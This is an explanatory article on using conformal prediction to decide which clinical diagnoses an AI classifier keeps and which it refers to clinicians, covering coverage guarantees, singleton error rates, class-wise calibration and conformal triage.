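# Conformal prediction for dividing clinical decisions between AI and clinicians

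## How a prediction set is made and how it routes a patient

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that expresses a machine-learning model's uncertainty as a list of possible answers. An ordinary diagnostic classifier returns one label for each patient, such as "melanoma". A conformal predictor uses the classifier's output to produce a prediction set, which may hold one diagnosis, several or none. Whoever sets it up chooses in advance the share of patients whose set should contain the true diagnosis, such as 90%. Researchers have proposed accepting the AI's answer when the set holds a single label and sending every other case to a clinician.

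Conformal prediction goes back to *Learning by Transduction* (1998), where Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik modified a support-vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) to give a measure of the evidence for each prediction. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version today, dates from 2002, according to the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

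### Why a classifier's probabilities need checking

A neural network that classifies images computes one raw number for each possible label. A formula called softmax then raises the constant e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results for all labels. The resulting values are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, for example 0.90 for a benign mole, 0.07 for melanoma and 0.03 for something else. Softmax doesn't ensure that the model is right 90% of the time when it gives a label 0.90, even though the values look like probabilities. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call them pseudo-probabilities in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* and note that sparse or biased training data can make them unreliable as a basis for decisions.

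A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who gives a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days in a year. The forecasts are about right if it rains on 38 of those days (76%), but unreliable if it rains on only 20 (40%), even if each forecast seemed sensible on the day.

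Neural networks have a mixed record on calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of that period were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade before. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that some of the newest image models were among the best calibrated, so calibration does not always worsen as accuracy improves.

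In medicine, the larger problem is that a model calibrated on data from one source is often poorly calibrated on data from another. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,638 experiments with eight models on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Calibration mostly worsened on images from other sources. They also ranked correction methods on the original data and again on the new data, and the first ranking did not significantly predict the second in any of 30 comparisons.

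The error can even change direction between sites. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026), a study of thyroid cancer, the model's average predicted risk was 7.3% for the internal test patients, while the observed rate was 15.6%. At an outside site, the average predicted risk was 24.1% and the observed rate was 14.8%. Raising every predicted risk to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

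Chatbot-style models can also state a confidence in their answer, which differs from a softmax value but is no safer to accept without checking. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, tested six such models on questions about brain MRI slices. Average stated confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 and was highest for the most accurate model. Depending on the model, 33% to 46% of all answers were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 0.8, so a rule that accepted every answer with that much confidence would have accepted all of these errors.

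### From probabilities to a set

Split conformal prediction uses patients with known diagnoses to measure how low the classifier's probability for the true diagnosis tends to fall. It then uses this to set the minimum probability for including a diagnosis in the prediction set, without changing the classifier's probabilities.

Making a prediction set starts with a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to its true label. If the classifier gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.10, and if it gave 0.15, the score is 0.85, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The scores are then sorted from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉. Here n is the number of calibration cases, ε is the error level (the share of sets allowed to omit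 the true label), and the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

A new patient's true label is unknown, so the procedure tests each possible label. It subtracts the label's probability from 1 and includes the label in the set if the result does not exceed the threshold. Clinical work such as *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* (2026), on coronary artery disease, uses the same procedure.

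Take an invented classifier of skin lesions with three labels: benign mole, melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth. There are 99 calibration cases and the error level is 10%. The rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.60. In plain terms, the classifier gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.40 in 90 of the 99 cases, and 0.40 becomes the entry requirement for new patients. Three of them arrive, with these probabilities and, in brackets, scores:

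| Patient | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.93) | 0.03 (0.97) | mole |
| Second | 0.48 (0.52) | 0.42 (0.58) | 0.10 (0.90) | mole, melanoma |
| Third | 0.36 (0.64) | 0.33 (0.67) | 0.31 (0.69) | empty |

The first patient's set is a singleton, a set with exactly one label. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) stresses that each case belongs to one class and the set lists the plausible candidates, so the second patient's set means that the lesion could be a mole or a melanoma, not both. The set doesn't show which is more likely unless the software displays the probabilities next to it.

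An empty set is harder to interpret. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a sign of novelty, meaning a case unlike those the model learned from, and a two-label set as a sign of ambiguity. That interpretation suits scores that measure how unusual a case is. It does not fit the third patient, whose set is empty because the case is plainly ambiguous, with three diagnoses almost equally probable and none reaching 0.40. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) also notes that the score used here, often abbreviated LAC, can produce empty sets for ambiguous inputs.

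A stricter error level can turn an empty set into a full one. At ε = 5%, the rank rises to 95. If the 95th score is 0.70, the entry requirement drops to 0.30 and all three labels enter the third patient's previously empty set, even though the labels' probabilities have not changed. Sadinle and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulation with three classes. At an error level of 20%, there is a region of empty sets. At 10%, this region shrinks and a region of overlapping labels appears. At 5%, the empty region is gone.

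An unfamiliar case may not give an empty set. If the classifier puts 0.95 on one label for an image unlike anything in its training data, the result is a singleton. The brain MRI audit gives some reason to worry about this, because the one medically trained model it tested too often classed pictures that were not brain scans as brain MRI.

Some software avoids empty sets, and how it does so can affect where a patient is routed. Sadinle and colleagues describe two remedies. One replaces an empty set with an ordinary classifier's answer, so the third patient would get the singleton "mole", with a probability of 0.36. The other loosens the thresholds until no set is empty, which can show the ambiguity by producing a set with several labels.

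### What the guarantee promises

Coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the true label. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1−ε. The guarantee follows from ranking the new patient's score for the true diagnosis among the 99 calibration scores. If the new patient is the same sort of case as the others, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It does not exceed the threshold in the first 90, so the set has a 90 in 100 chance of containing the true diagnosis. The formula uses n+1 because the new patient counts as the hundredth case.

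The argument requires no assumptions about the disease or the classifier's quality. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid coverage. The sets would be large and useless, because a procedure can always reach its coverage target by listing more diagnoses.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. This is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that all cases are independent draws from one population, but it can still easily fail in hospitals. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of an MRI classifier calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but used where only 5% of patients are infants. A new scanner or a different hospital can also make the calibration cases differ from the patients seen in use, a problem called distribution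 shift. Reweighting the calibration cases can sometimes restore the guarantee, if the change in patient mix is known and the relationship between findings and diagnosis has stayed the same.

Even without any shift, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a hospital's one set may be higher or lower. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, coverage with 99 calibration cases has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it typically falls between 88% and 92%, and they consider that many cases sufficient for most purposes. The skin-lesion study *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) used about 500 calibration cases.

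The guarantee is also an average over patients, called marginal coverage, so the target coverage is not guaranteed for any one person or group. The third patient above has an empty set, which cannot contain the true diagnosis whatever the target. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that are always right for A and always wrong for B have exactly 90% coverage.

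A 95% confidence level describes how often the prediction set includes the correct diagnosis over many patients, but people often read it as a probability for one patient. Hullman and colleagues warn that applied papers sometimes present the method as a personalised measure of uncertainty, and the skin-lesion study does so when it describes an uncertainty bound for each individual that is useful for personalised healthcare. Bellotti and Zhao do something similar in their example, where a patient receives the set {B, D} at a 95% confidence level and they explain this as a 95% probability that the disease is B or D. A guarantee for each individual would require further assumptions. Sadinle and colleagues note that when patients differ on continuous measurements, the only method that could give this guarantee for every possible population is one that lists every label every time.

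If 95% of lesions are moles, a procedure that always returned "mole" alone would have 95% coverage and would miss every melanoma. Class-wise calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, prevents such failures on rare diseases by computing a separate threshold for each diagnosis from the calibration cases that truly have it. A new patient's melanoma score is compared with the melanoma threshold, and the mole score with the mole threshold. Coverage is then at least 1−ε among patients with melanoma and, separately, among patients with moles.

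This changes who gets a singleton. Suppose 19 of the calibration cases are melanomas. The rank for that class is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the classifier is weak on melanoma, the 18th score might be 0.80, so melanoma would enter the set at a probability of 0.20 or more. A patient with 0.70 for mole and 0.25 for melanoma would get the singleton "mole" under the shared threshold of 0.60, but class-wise calibration would add melanoma to the set. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) sets thresholds this way for Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism and healthy controls.

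Class-wise calibration requires more data because each diagnosis needs its own calibration cases. At an error level of 10%, a diagnosis with fewer than nine such cases has no score at the required rank, so its label must enter every prediction set, and no patient can get a set containing only another diagnosis. Class-wise calibration also balances coverage only across diagnoses. Equal coverage across age groups or skin tones requires separate thresholds for those groups and even more cases.

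### Accept or refer

Under the accept-or-refer rule, the AI's label stands if the set contains exactly one label, and the patient goes to a clinician if it contains several or none. Of the three patients above, the first keeps the AI's label and the other two are referred, so the referral rate (the share of cases sent to a clinician) is two in three.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues state the rule formally for problems with two labels and place it in the research on classifiers that may decline to answer, which C.-K. Chow began in 1957. Chow's rule refuses a case when its highest probability falls below a cut-off. With two labels and a shared threshold of 0.60, the conformal rule is nearly the same, because a set is a singleton exactly when the higher probability is above 0.60. But conformal prediction sets its cut-off from labelled cases and a chosen error level, so nobody has to assume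 that the model's probabilities are accurate. The error level applies to all sets together, however, and the error rate among the accepted singletons can be higher.

Prediction sets appeal to clinicians partly because a set with several labels resembles a differential diagnosis, the list of candidate conditions that a doctor works through with further tests. In Bellotti and Zhao's example, a doctor faced with {B, D} orders tests to tell the two apart. *A conformalized learning of a prediction set with applications to medical imaging* (2024) similarly argues that sets can help rule out many possibilities and send the patient promptly to the right specialist. Hullman and colleagues add that a short list may direct the attention of a hurried doctor, who might otherwise be guided by recent cases. They also think that doctors may find the idea of 95% coverage familiar, though even researchers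 misread 95% confidence intervals.

Some evidence suggests that prediction sets hold useful information. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the set still contained the true label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. In one breast cancer case, the set included the aggressive triple-negative type as well as "indeterminate", a label that alone would have led to more biomarker tests and delayed treatment. A clinician would still have had to pick the right label from the set.

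Conformal prediction could also save clinicians time. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a classifier that handles the easy cases and leaves the difficult ones to people, who then have more time for them. The time saved depends on how many prediction sets contain only one outcome, which coverage does not measure. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used class-wise calibration to predict preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. Coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes, so the accept-or-refer rule would still have sent those patients to clinicians.

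## What theory guarantees about the accepted cases

Under the accept-or-refer rule, a 95% coverage target applies to all prediction sets together, including those of referred patients, so a hospital cannot assume that 95% of the accepted labels will be right. When only two diagnoses are possible, a set that lists both always contains the right one, so these patients raise coverage even though the AI has not chosen between the diagnoses. The misses must fall on the other patients, mostly those with singletons. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, write that a singleton's chance of error is "almost guaranteed" to be higher than the error level. The coverage guarantee applies before anyone has seen the set, and once the set is known, the chance of a miss depends heavily on its size.

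### The error rate among singletons

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the singleton error rate, σ, for problems with two diagnoses. Each patient's set is empty, a singleton or a pair. An empty set always misses the true diagnosis, a pair never does, and a singleton misses it at the rate σ. Together these must add up to the error level:

ε = P(empty) × 1 + P(singleton) × σ + P(pair) × 0

Solving for σ gives:

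σ = (ε − P(empty)) / P(singleton)

With 1,000 patients and an error level of 5%, about 50 sets miss the true diagnosis. If there are 400 singletons and 600 pairs, all 50 misses are among the singletons, so 12.5% of the accepted labels are wrong. If there are 400 singletons, 580 pairs and 20 empty sets, the empty sets account for 20 of the misses, and 30 of the 400 singletons (7.5%) are wrong.

The equation is exact for a version of the method that breaks ties between scores at random, because that version's miss rate is exactly ε. The ordinary version misses at most that often on average, so the formula gives an upper bound. The difference is usually small. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, without ties, average coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1) for n calibration cases, or about 0.1 percentage points when n is 1,000.

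The example with 20 empty sets could not occur with the score used earlier for the skin lesions, 1 minus the label's probability. Two probabilities that add up to 1 can both meet the entry requirement only if it is 0.5 or less, and can both fall short only if it is more than 0.5. One threshold can therefore produce pairs or empty sets, but not both. When such a system refers patients because both diagnoses are plausible, σ equals ε divided by the share of singletons, so it is always more than ε. Producing both pairs and empty sets requires a score calculated independently for each label, such as the distance to the nearest known case with that diagnosis. With enough empty sets, σ can fall below ε. In the example with 400 singletons, that requires more than 30 empty sets.

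Conformal predictors with the same coverage can have very different error rates on the accepted cases. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, describe two ways to reach 90% coverage when there are two possible diagnoses. In the first, 80% of patients get a correct singleton, 10% a wrong singleton and 10% a pair, so one in nine accepted labels is wrong. In the second, 90% get a pair and 10% a wrong singleton, so every accepted label is wrong.

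Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that nobody should use singletons to pick out the more accurate predictions, although several papers have done so, including one on prostate biopsies. They argue that singletons are often more accurate only because the classifier's own confidence is informative, and that the conformal step adds no control over their accuracy. This is a fair objection to choosing 95% coverage and expecting 95% accuracy among the singletons, but a weaker one to a hospital using the formula to work out σ and choosing ε accordingly. Even then, the hospital has only an estimate of σ, whereas the methods they recommend can guarantee a chosen accuracy among the accepted cases with high probability.

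With three or more diagnoses, a set with several labels can also miss the true one, for example when a patient with melanoma gets the set {mole, keratosis}. These misses count toward ε, so fewer of the allowed misses can fall on singletons, and the formula becomes an upper bound on the singleton error rate. If 10 of the 580 sets with several labels miss in the example above, 20 of the 400 singletons are wrong, which is 5% instead of 7.5%. With a classifier for seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues found that singletons contained the true label more often than the target required, while overall coverage was almost exactly on target. Misses among the larger sets may help explain this.

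To get an estimate instead of a bound, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting the problem into one yes-or-no question for each diagnosis. *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2024) extended the approach to several classes and reported reliable error estimates on six datasets.

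### Estimating the error and choosing a referral rate

A hospital can estimate σ without knowing any of the new patients' true diagnoses. The estimate is (nε − e)/s, where n is the number of new patients, e the number of empty sets and s the number of singletons. In the example, it is (1,000 × 0.05 − 20)/400, or 7.5%. This is the expected share of wrong labels among the 400 singletons, and it does not show which ones are wrong.

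The estimate takes the number of misses from the guarantee, so it depends on exchangeability. If a new scanner raises the number of misses from 50 to 80 while the set sizes stay the same, the estimate is still 7.5%, but 60 of the 400 accepted labels are wrong, or 15%. With two diagnoses and 40% singletons, each percentage point of lost coverage adds 2.5 points to the singleton error rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also found the estimate noisy at high error levels, where there are many empty sets and few singletons.

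Johansson and colleagues had used a simpler formula, which divides the expected number of misses by the number of accepted predictions and ignores empty sets. It applies to a slightly different rule, which ranks patients by the model's confidence and can accept the most likely label even when the set is empty. In the example, the rule would accept 420 patients, and the formula would estimate their error rate at 50/420, or 11.9%. They tested the method with decision trees and random forests on ten two-class datasets, rejecting between 10% and 90% of cases. On the credit dataset they describe in most detail, the estimated accuracy was almost identical to the actual accuracy at every rejection level, while the uncalibrated models overestimated theirs.

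Repeating the estimate for many values of ε gives an error-reject curve, which plots the error rate among accepted cases against the share of cases referred. These invented figures for 1,000 patients show its typical shape:

| ε | Empty sets | Singletons | Pairs | Referral rate | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 200 | 795 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 580 | 60% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 30 | 700 | 270 | 30% | 10.0% |
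| 20% | 100 | 700 | 200 | 30% | 14.3% |

As ε rises, pairs lose a label and become singletons, so the referral rate falls. Eventually singletons start to lose their only label, and the referral rate levels off and then rises. The last two rows have the same referral rate but different error rates. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues advise choosing the smaller ε in such a case.

The curve may also show that the desired workload is out of reach. In their experiment with a nearest-neighbour method on a chemistry dataset, at most about 40% of the sets were singletons, so no error level could bring the referral rate below about 60%. On a spam email dataset, very low error rates were possible only with a high referral rate. None of their three datasets was medical. They suggest that ε should depend on the resources a referral takes and how serious an error is.

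### Rare diseases

An AI can have a low singleton error rate and still miss every case of a rare disease. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) have a disease and the AI returns the singleton "healthy" for everyone. Coverage is 98%, above a 95% target, and only 2% of the singletons are wrong. But all 20 patients with the disease get the wrong answer, and the rule refers none of them to a clinician.

Calibration with a shared threshold doesn't prevent this. With 1,000 calibration cases and an error level of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, so 49 scores may lie above it. All 20 patients with the disease can be among those 49, and it makes no difference how far above the threshold their scores are.

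Mehrtens and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their skin-lesion data. They trained five networks and calibrated each on ten random samples of 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but it was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma.

Class-wise calibration fixes this failure, because at most 5% of the patients with the disease, or one of the 20, should then get a set that omits it. Vovk (2012) proves this guarantee in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* and notes that it controls the equivalents of false positive and false negative rates. A hospital could choose a 1% error level for cancer and 10% for healthy tissue. Class-wise coverage also still holds if diseases become more or less common, as long as patients with a given diagnosis look the same as before. With a shared threshold, coverage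 can fall below the target, as it did when Mehrtens and colleagues changed the mix of labels in their test images of lymph-node tissue.

Class-wise calibration does not ensure that an accepted label is likely to be right. Among the 980 healthy patients, an error level of 5% allows 49 sets without the label "healthy". If there are no empty sets, these 49 patients all get the singleton "disease". Suppose 10 of the 20 patients who have the disease also get that singleton. Then 49 of the 59 "disease" singletons (83%) are wrong, although coverage is 95% for both diagnoses. The "healthy" singletons might include only one error in 600. Other methods are needed to guarantee the share of "disease" or "healthy" singletons that are correct (the positive and negative predictive values).

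A hospital also cannot estimate σ separately for each true diagnosis, because it would have to count the empty sets and singletons among patients who really have the disease, and nobody knows yet who they are. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues mention a cautious estimate that assumes no empty sets, and suggest that frequencies from the training data may do better. For groups defined by known characteristics such as age or sex, the hospital can count the sets in each group and apply the usual formula. But separate thresholds for every combination of diagnosis and patient group require a calibration set for each, and Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether so much extra data would be better used to improve the classifier.

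### Calibrating once with few cases

The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which papers often present as an advantage, but it is an average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the guarantee misleading in medicine. The average describes a hospital's experience only if the hospital keeps recalibrating with fresh cases. In practice, a hospital calibrates once, or rarely, and then uses the same threshold for many patients. If the calibration sample was unlucky, coverage stays low for all of them.

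They tested this on images of colon tissue with nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images, calibrated it many times on separate sets of 10, 50 or 200 images, and measured the coverage each set produced. Average coverage was above the 90% target at every set size. With sets of 10 images, however, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, and such shortfalls disappeared only with sets of 200.

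A short calculation reproduces their result. With ten cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of scores in the population, which has a probability of 0.85 to the power of 10, or 19.7%. Vovk's general formula gives a probability of about 11% for 50 cases and less than 2% for 200.

Class-wise calibration can easily leave a rare diagnosis with only ten cases. A calibration set of 500 patients, for example, contains only about ten with a disease that affects 2% of them. The critique therefore matters most for the diagnoses that class-wise calibration is supposed to protect. Kladny and colleagues do not reject conformal prediction when calibration sets are large, and they exempt some related methods, such as learn-then-test, from their argument.

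In simulations, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) found that the average guarantee predicted actual coverage well with 1,000 calibration cases but not with far fewer. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) reports that small calibration sets also make the size of the prediction sets unstable. A hospital's referral rate may therefore depend partly on which cases it happened to calibrate with.

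Earlier formulas for the singleton error rate left out this source of uncertainty. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point to work by Linusson and colleagues in 2016 and Bortolussi and colleagues in 2019, which used nearly the right formula but treated the miss rate as exactly ε. For a system calibrated once, that is approximately true only if the calibration set is large. The correction adds a margin to ε that depends on the number of calibration cases, n, and on δ, the accepted risk that the margin is too small:

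corrected ε = ε + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 10%, the margin is 3.4 percentage points. A system run at an error level of 5% then has a true miss rate of at most 8.4%, with 90% confidence. In the example with 400 singletons and 20 empty sets, the upper limit on σ rises from 7.5% to 16%. Vovk calls this margin simple but somewhat crude, and gives a more precise calculation that lowers the upper limits to about 5.9% for the miss rate and about 9.7% for σ. A hospital that wants to keep the true miss rate below 5% can run the system at a stricter error level, 1.6% by the simple formula.

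A calibration set can also be too small to give any usable threshold, because the threshold's rank, ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉, cannot be higher than the number of scores, n. So (n+1)(1−ε) must be at most n, which rearranges to:

n ≥ (1−ε)/ε

Calibration needs at least 19 cases for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Every prediction set then contains every diagnosis, so the rule refers every patient to a clinician. Under class-wise calibration, the minimum applies to each diagnosis separately. Finding 999 patients with a disease that affects 2% of the population would require a sample of about 50,000 people.

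The minimum number of cases is also far too small for reliable coverage. With 19 cases and a 95% target, the worst score alone sets the threshold, and the probability that true coverage is below 90% is 13.5% (0.9^19).

### Guarantees for an individual patient

Average coverage is of limited use to an individual patient. Barber and colleagues argue that a patient who receives inaccurate information is not comforted by knowing that someone else's prediction was very precise.

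No method can give a useful guarantee of coverage for every individual without further assumptions. When a patient's record includes continuous measurements, probably no calibration case matches it exactly, so the calibration data cannot show whether the relationship between findings and disease is different at exactly that point. A method that guaranteed 95% coverage for every individual, whatever the population, would have to allow for this possibility for each diagnosis. Vovk shows that it would have to include each label at least 95% of the time, even one that was very unlikely for the patient. With two diagnoses, the average set would have at least 1.9 labels, so at most 10% of patients could get a singleton, and the accept-or-refer rule would be almost useless.

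Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But the prediction sets would be much larger, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better when predicting a numerical outcome. More useful guarantees are possible if the hospital names the subgroups in advance or asks only for good coverage among patients who resemble one another.

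Marginal coverage limits how many patients can have low individual coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that with 95% marginal coverage, at least 80% of patients have an individual coverage of 75% or more. If more than 20% of patients had a miss probability above 25%, the average miss probability would exceed 5%. By the same argument, at least 90% of patients have an individual coverage of 50% or more. For 95% of patients, the lower bound on coverage is zero, which is uninformative.

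Colombo also derives a tighter bound that uses the variance in coverage between cases. On a standard set of everyday images, the estimated variance was 0.007. If that estimate is right, at least 95% of cases had individual coverage of about 58% or more. None of these bounds identifies the patients with poor coverage, so a doctor cannot use them to judge whether a particular singleton is safe to accept.

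### Misreadings in medical papers

In her 2024 blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman collected four misconceptions from papers on medical uses of the method. The first is that it measures uncertainty for the individual patient, an easy mistake because each prediction set depends on that patient's data. A reader asked whether it was acceptable to say that a patient "cannot be classified" at the desired confidence level. Hullman thought so, as long as nobody took this to mean that the true probability for that patient was known.

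Two of the misconceptions concern distribution shift. In the usual version, the score behind a prediction set measures only how poorly a label fits the model's output for a patient, but some papers describe it as a measure of how unusual the patient is, as if it could detect a change in the population. Methods that preserve coverage under a shift also need assumptions, since someone has to specify which kinds of shift the guarantee should cover. Other papers cite these methods without mentioning these assumptions.

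The fourth misconception is common among critics, who sometimes reject conformal prediction altogether because its simplest version guarantees only marginal coverage. Hullman points out that other versions guarantee coverage for each class or group. Mehrtens and colleagues come close to this mistake in their abstract, where they call conformal predictions unreliable for individual classes and patient attributes. But they mention the remedies in the article and object mainly to the amount of data those remedies need.

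Hullman's main example of the first misconception is a *Nature Medicine* commentary by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023), *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*. It describes conformal prediction as turning a rough notion of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual", a claim the theory does not support.

Much of the commentary is sound, however. Banerji and colleagues argue that a model can be accurate on average and still give some patients poor advice, so doctors need to know when its predictions are uncertain. In their example, a patient with a headache gets a shortlist of possible causes instead of the single answer "migraine". They correctly state that, under some general assumptions, the shortlist contains the true diagnosis at the chosen confidence level. They also propose giving more weight to serious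 conditions, so that a dangerous but unlikely cause stays on the list.

Their account of short lists is more doubtful. They write that a long list is a sign that the clinician should gather more information, while a short one gives confidence in an accurate diagnosis if the model's confidence rests on reliable clinical evidence. The coverage guarantee doesn't ensure that condition. With two possible diagnoses, any set that misses the true one has one label or none, so the short lists contain all the errors. Several of the same authors were more cautious two years later in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), which calls the statistical frameworks needed for rigorous personalised assessments of uncertainty "currently incomplete".

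## Rules for deciding which cases the AI keeps

When there are two possible diagnoses and the score is 1 minus the label's probability, the accept-or-refer rule keeps the same cases as a simple cut-off on the model's probability. The objection that this makes prediction sets unnecessary is largely correct. Researchers have proposed several other ways to choose the AI's cases, including one that doesn't use prediction sets.

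### The rule as a cut-off

The two probabilities add up to 1, so an entry requirement of 0.20 gives a singleton exactly when the higher probability exceeds 0.80. With a requirement of 0.70, patients whose higher probability is below 0.70 get an empty set instead of a pair, but the rule still refers everyone whose higher probability is below a cut-off.

The conformal step therefore cannot change the order in which patients qualify for acceptance. If the model gives a wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.99, that case is among the first that the rule accepts at any error level. This supports the view of Mehrtens and colleagues that singletons are accurate because of the model's own confidence. MAPIE's *Set prediction example in the binary classification setting*, from the documentation of a conformal prediction software library, recommends against prediction sets for two-class problems and suggests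 calibrating the model's probabilities instead.

Class-wise calibration gives each class its own cut-off. If melanoma enters the prediction set at a probability of 0.20 and mole at 0.40, the AI answers "mole" when the melanoma probability is below 0.20 and "melanoma" when it is above 0.60. Between those values, the set contains both labels.

With three or more diagnoses, the size of the prediction set also depends on the second-highest probability. If a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.40 to enter the set, a patient with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 gets a set of one diagnosis, while a patient with 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03 gets a set of two. A cut-off on the highest probability would treat these two patients alike.

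Even with two diagnoses, conformal prediction is a principled way to choose the cut-off, because it relies on labelled cases instead of the model's stated probabilities. But coverage is an awkward target. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) points out that for selective classifiers, which either give one label or abstain, the coverage criterion adds errors and abstentions together. A classifier that is wrong for 3% of patients and abstains for 30% has 67% coverage, so a 95% target would rule out most referrals. Counting each referral as a prediction set that contains every label avoids this, but the target then limits wrong labels as a share of all patients, not of those whose cases the AI keeps.

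A hospital that cares about the accuracy of accepted answers can choose its cut-off based directly on that accuracy. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this approach and note that the number of labelled cases it needs depends on the model and the data.

### Conformal triage

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) divides patients into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. The hospital chooses a target positive predictive value for the high-risk group and a target negative predictive value for the low-risk group. The algorithm then searches for two cut-offs that achieve these values, without building a prediction set.

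The model gives each calibration scan a probability of being abnormal. The algorithm then tries a grid of upper cut-offs. For each one, it counts the scans above the cut-off and how many of them are normal, then calculates the upper end of a binomial confidence interval for the share of false alarms. It selects a cut-off where this upper limit is no higher than the allowed error. It sets the lower cut-off in the same way, using the abnormal scans that fall below it. For new patients, the algorithm abstains on any scan between the two cut-offs.

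The confidence interval adds a safety margin for small samples. Suppose the hospital allows 5% wrong labels in a group and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. With 59 calibration scans in the group and no errors, the upper limit is just under 5%, so the cut-off passes. With one error, the cut-off needs 93 scans to pass. The guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used, so it suits a system that a hospital calibrates once. To get both predictive values at once, the hospital can divide the accepted risk between the two tests.

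Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no earlier strategy for rejecting cases guaranteed an error rate regardless of the data distribution. Conformal triage had already offered such a guarantee for each of its two groups, using learn-then-test, a general method for choosing a model's settings by testing them on labelled data.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their algorithm on two datasets of stored head CT exams from Massachusetts General Hospital. The model was built to detect bleeding in the skull, but it also picked up other major abnormalities, such as brain tumours. The smaller dataset had 827 consecutive exams, which a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience had carefully labelled. The larger had 9,122 consecutive exams, with labels that software extracted from the text of the radiology reports and a senior neuroradiologist checked.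 The researchers used 3,000 exams from the larger dataset to set the cut-offs, then tested them on the rest and on the smaller dataset.

With targets of 90% for positive predictive value and 95% for negative predictive value, the algorithm abstained on 14% of the remaining exams in the larger dataset. It produced 8 false positives, or 5% of the exams it classified as high-risk. A single cut-off with the same negative predictive value and no abstentions produced 233 false positives, or 45% of the exams classified as high-risk.

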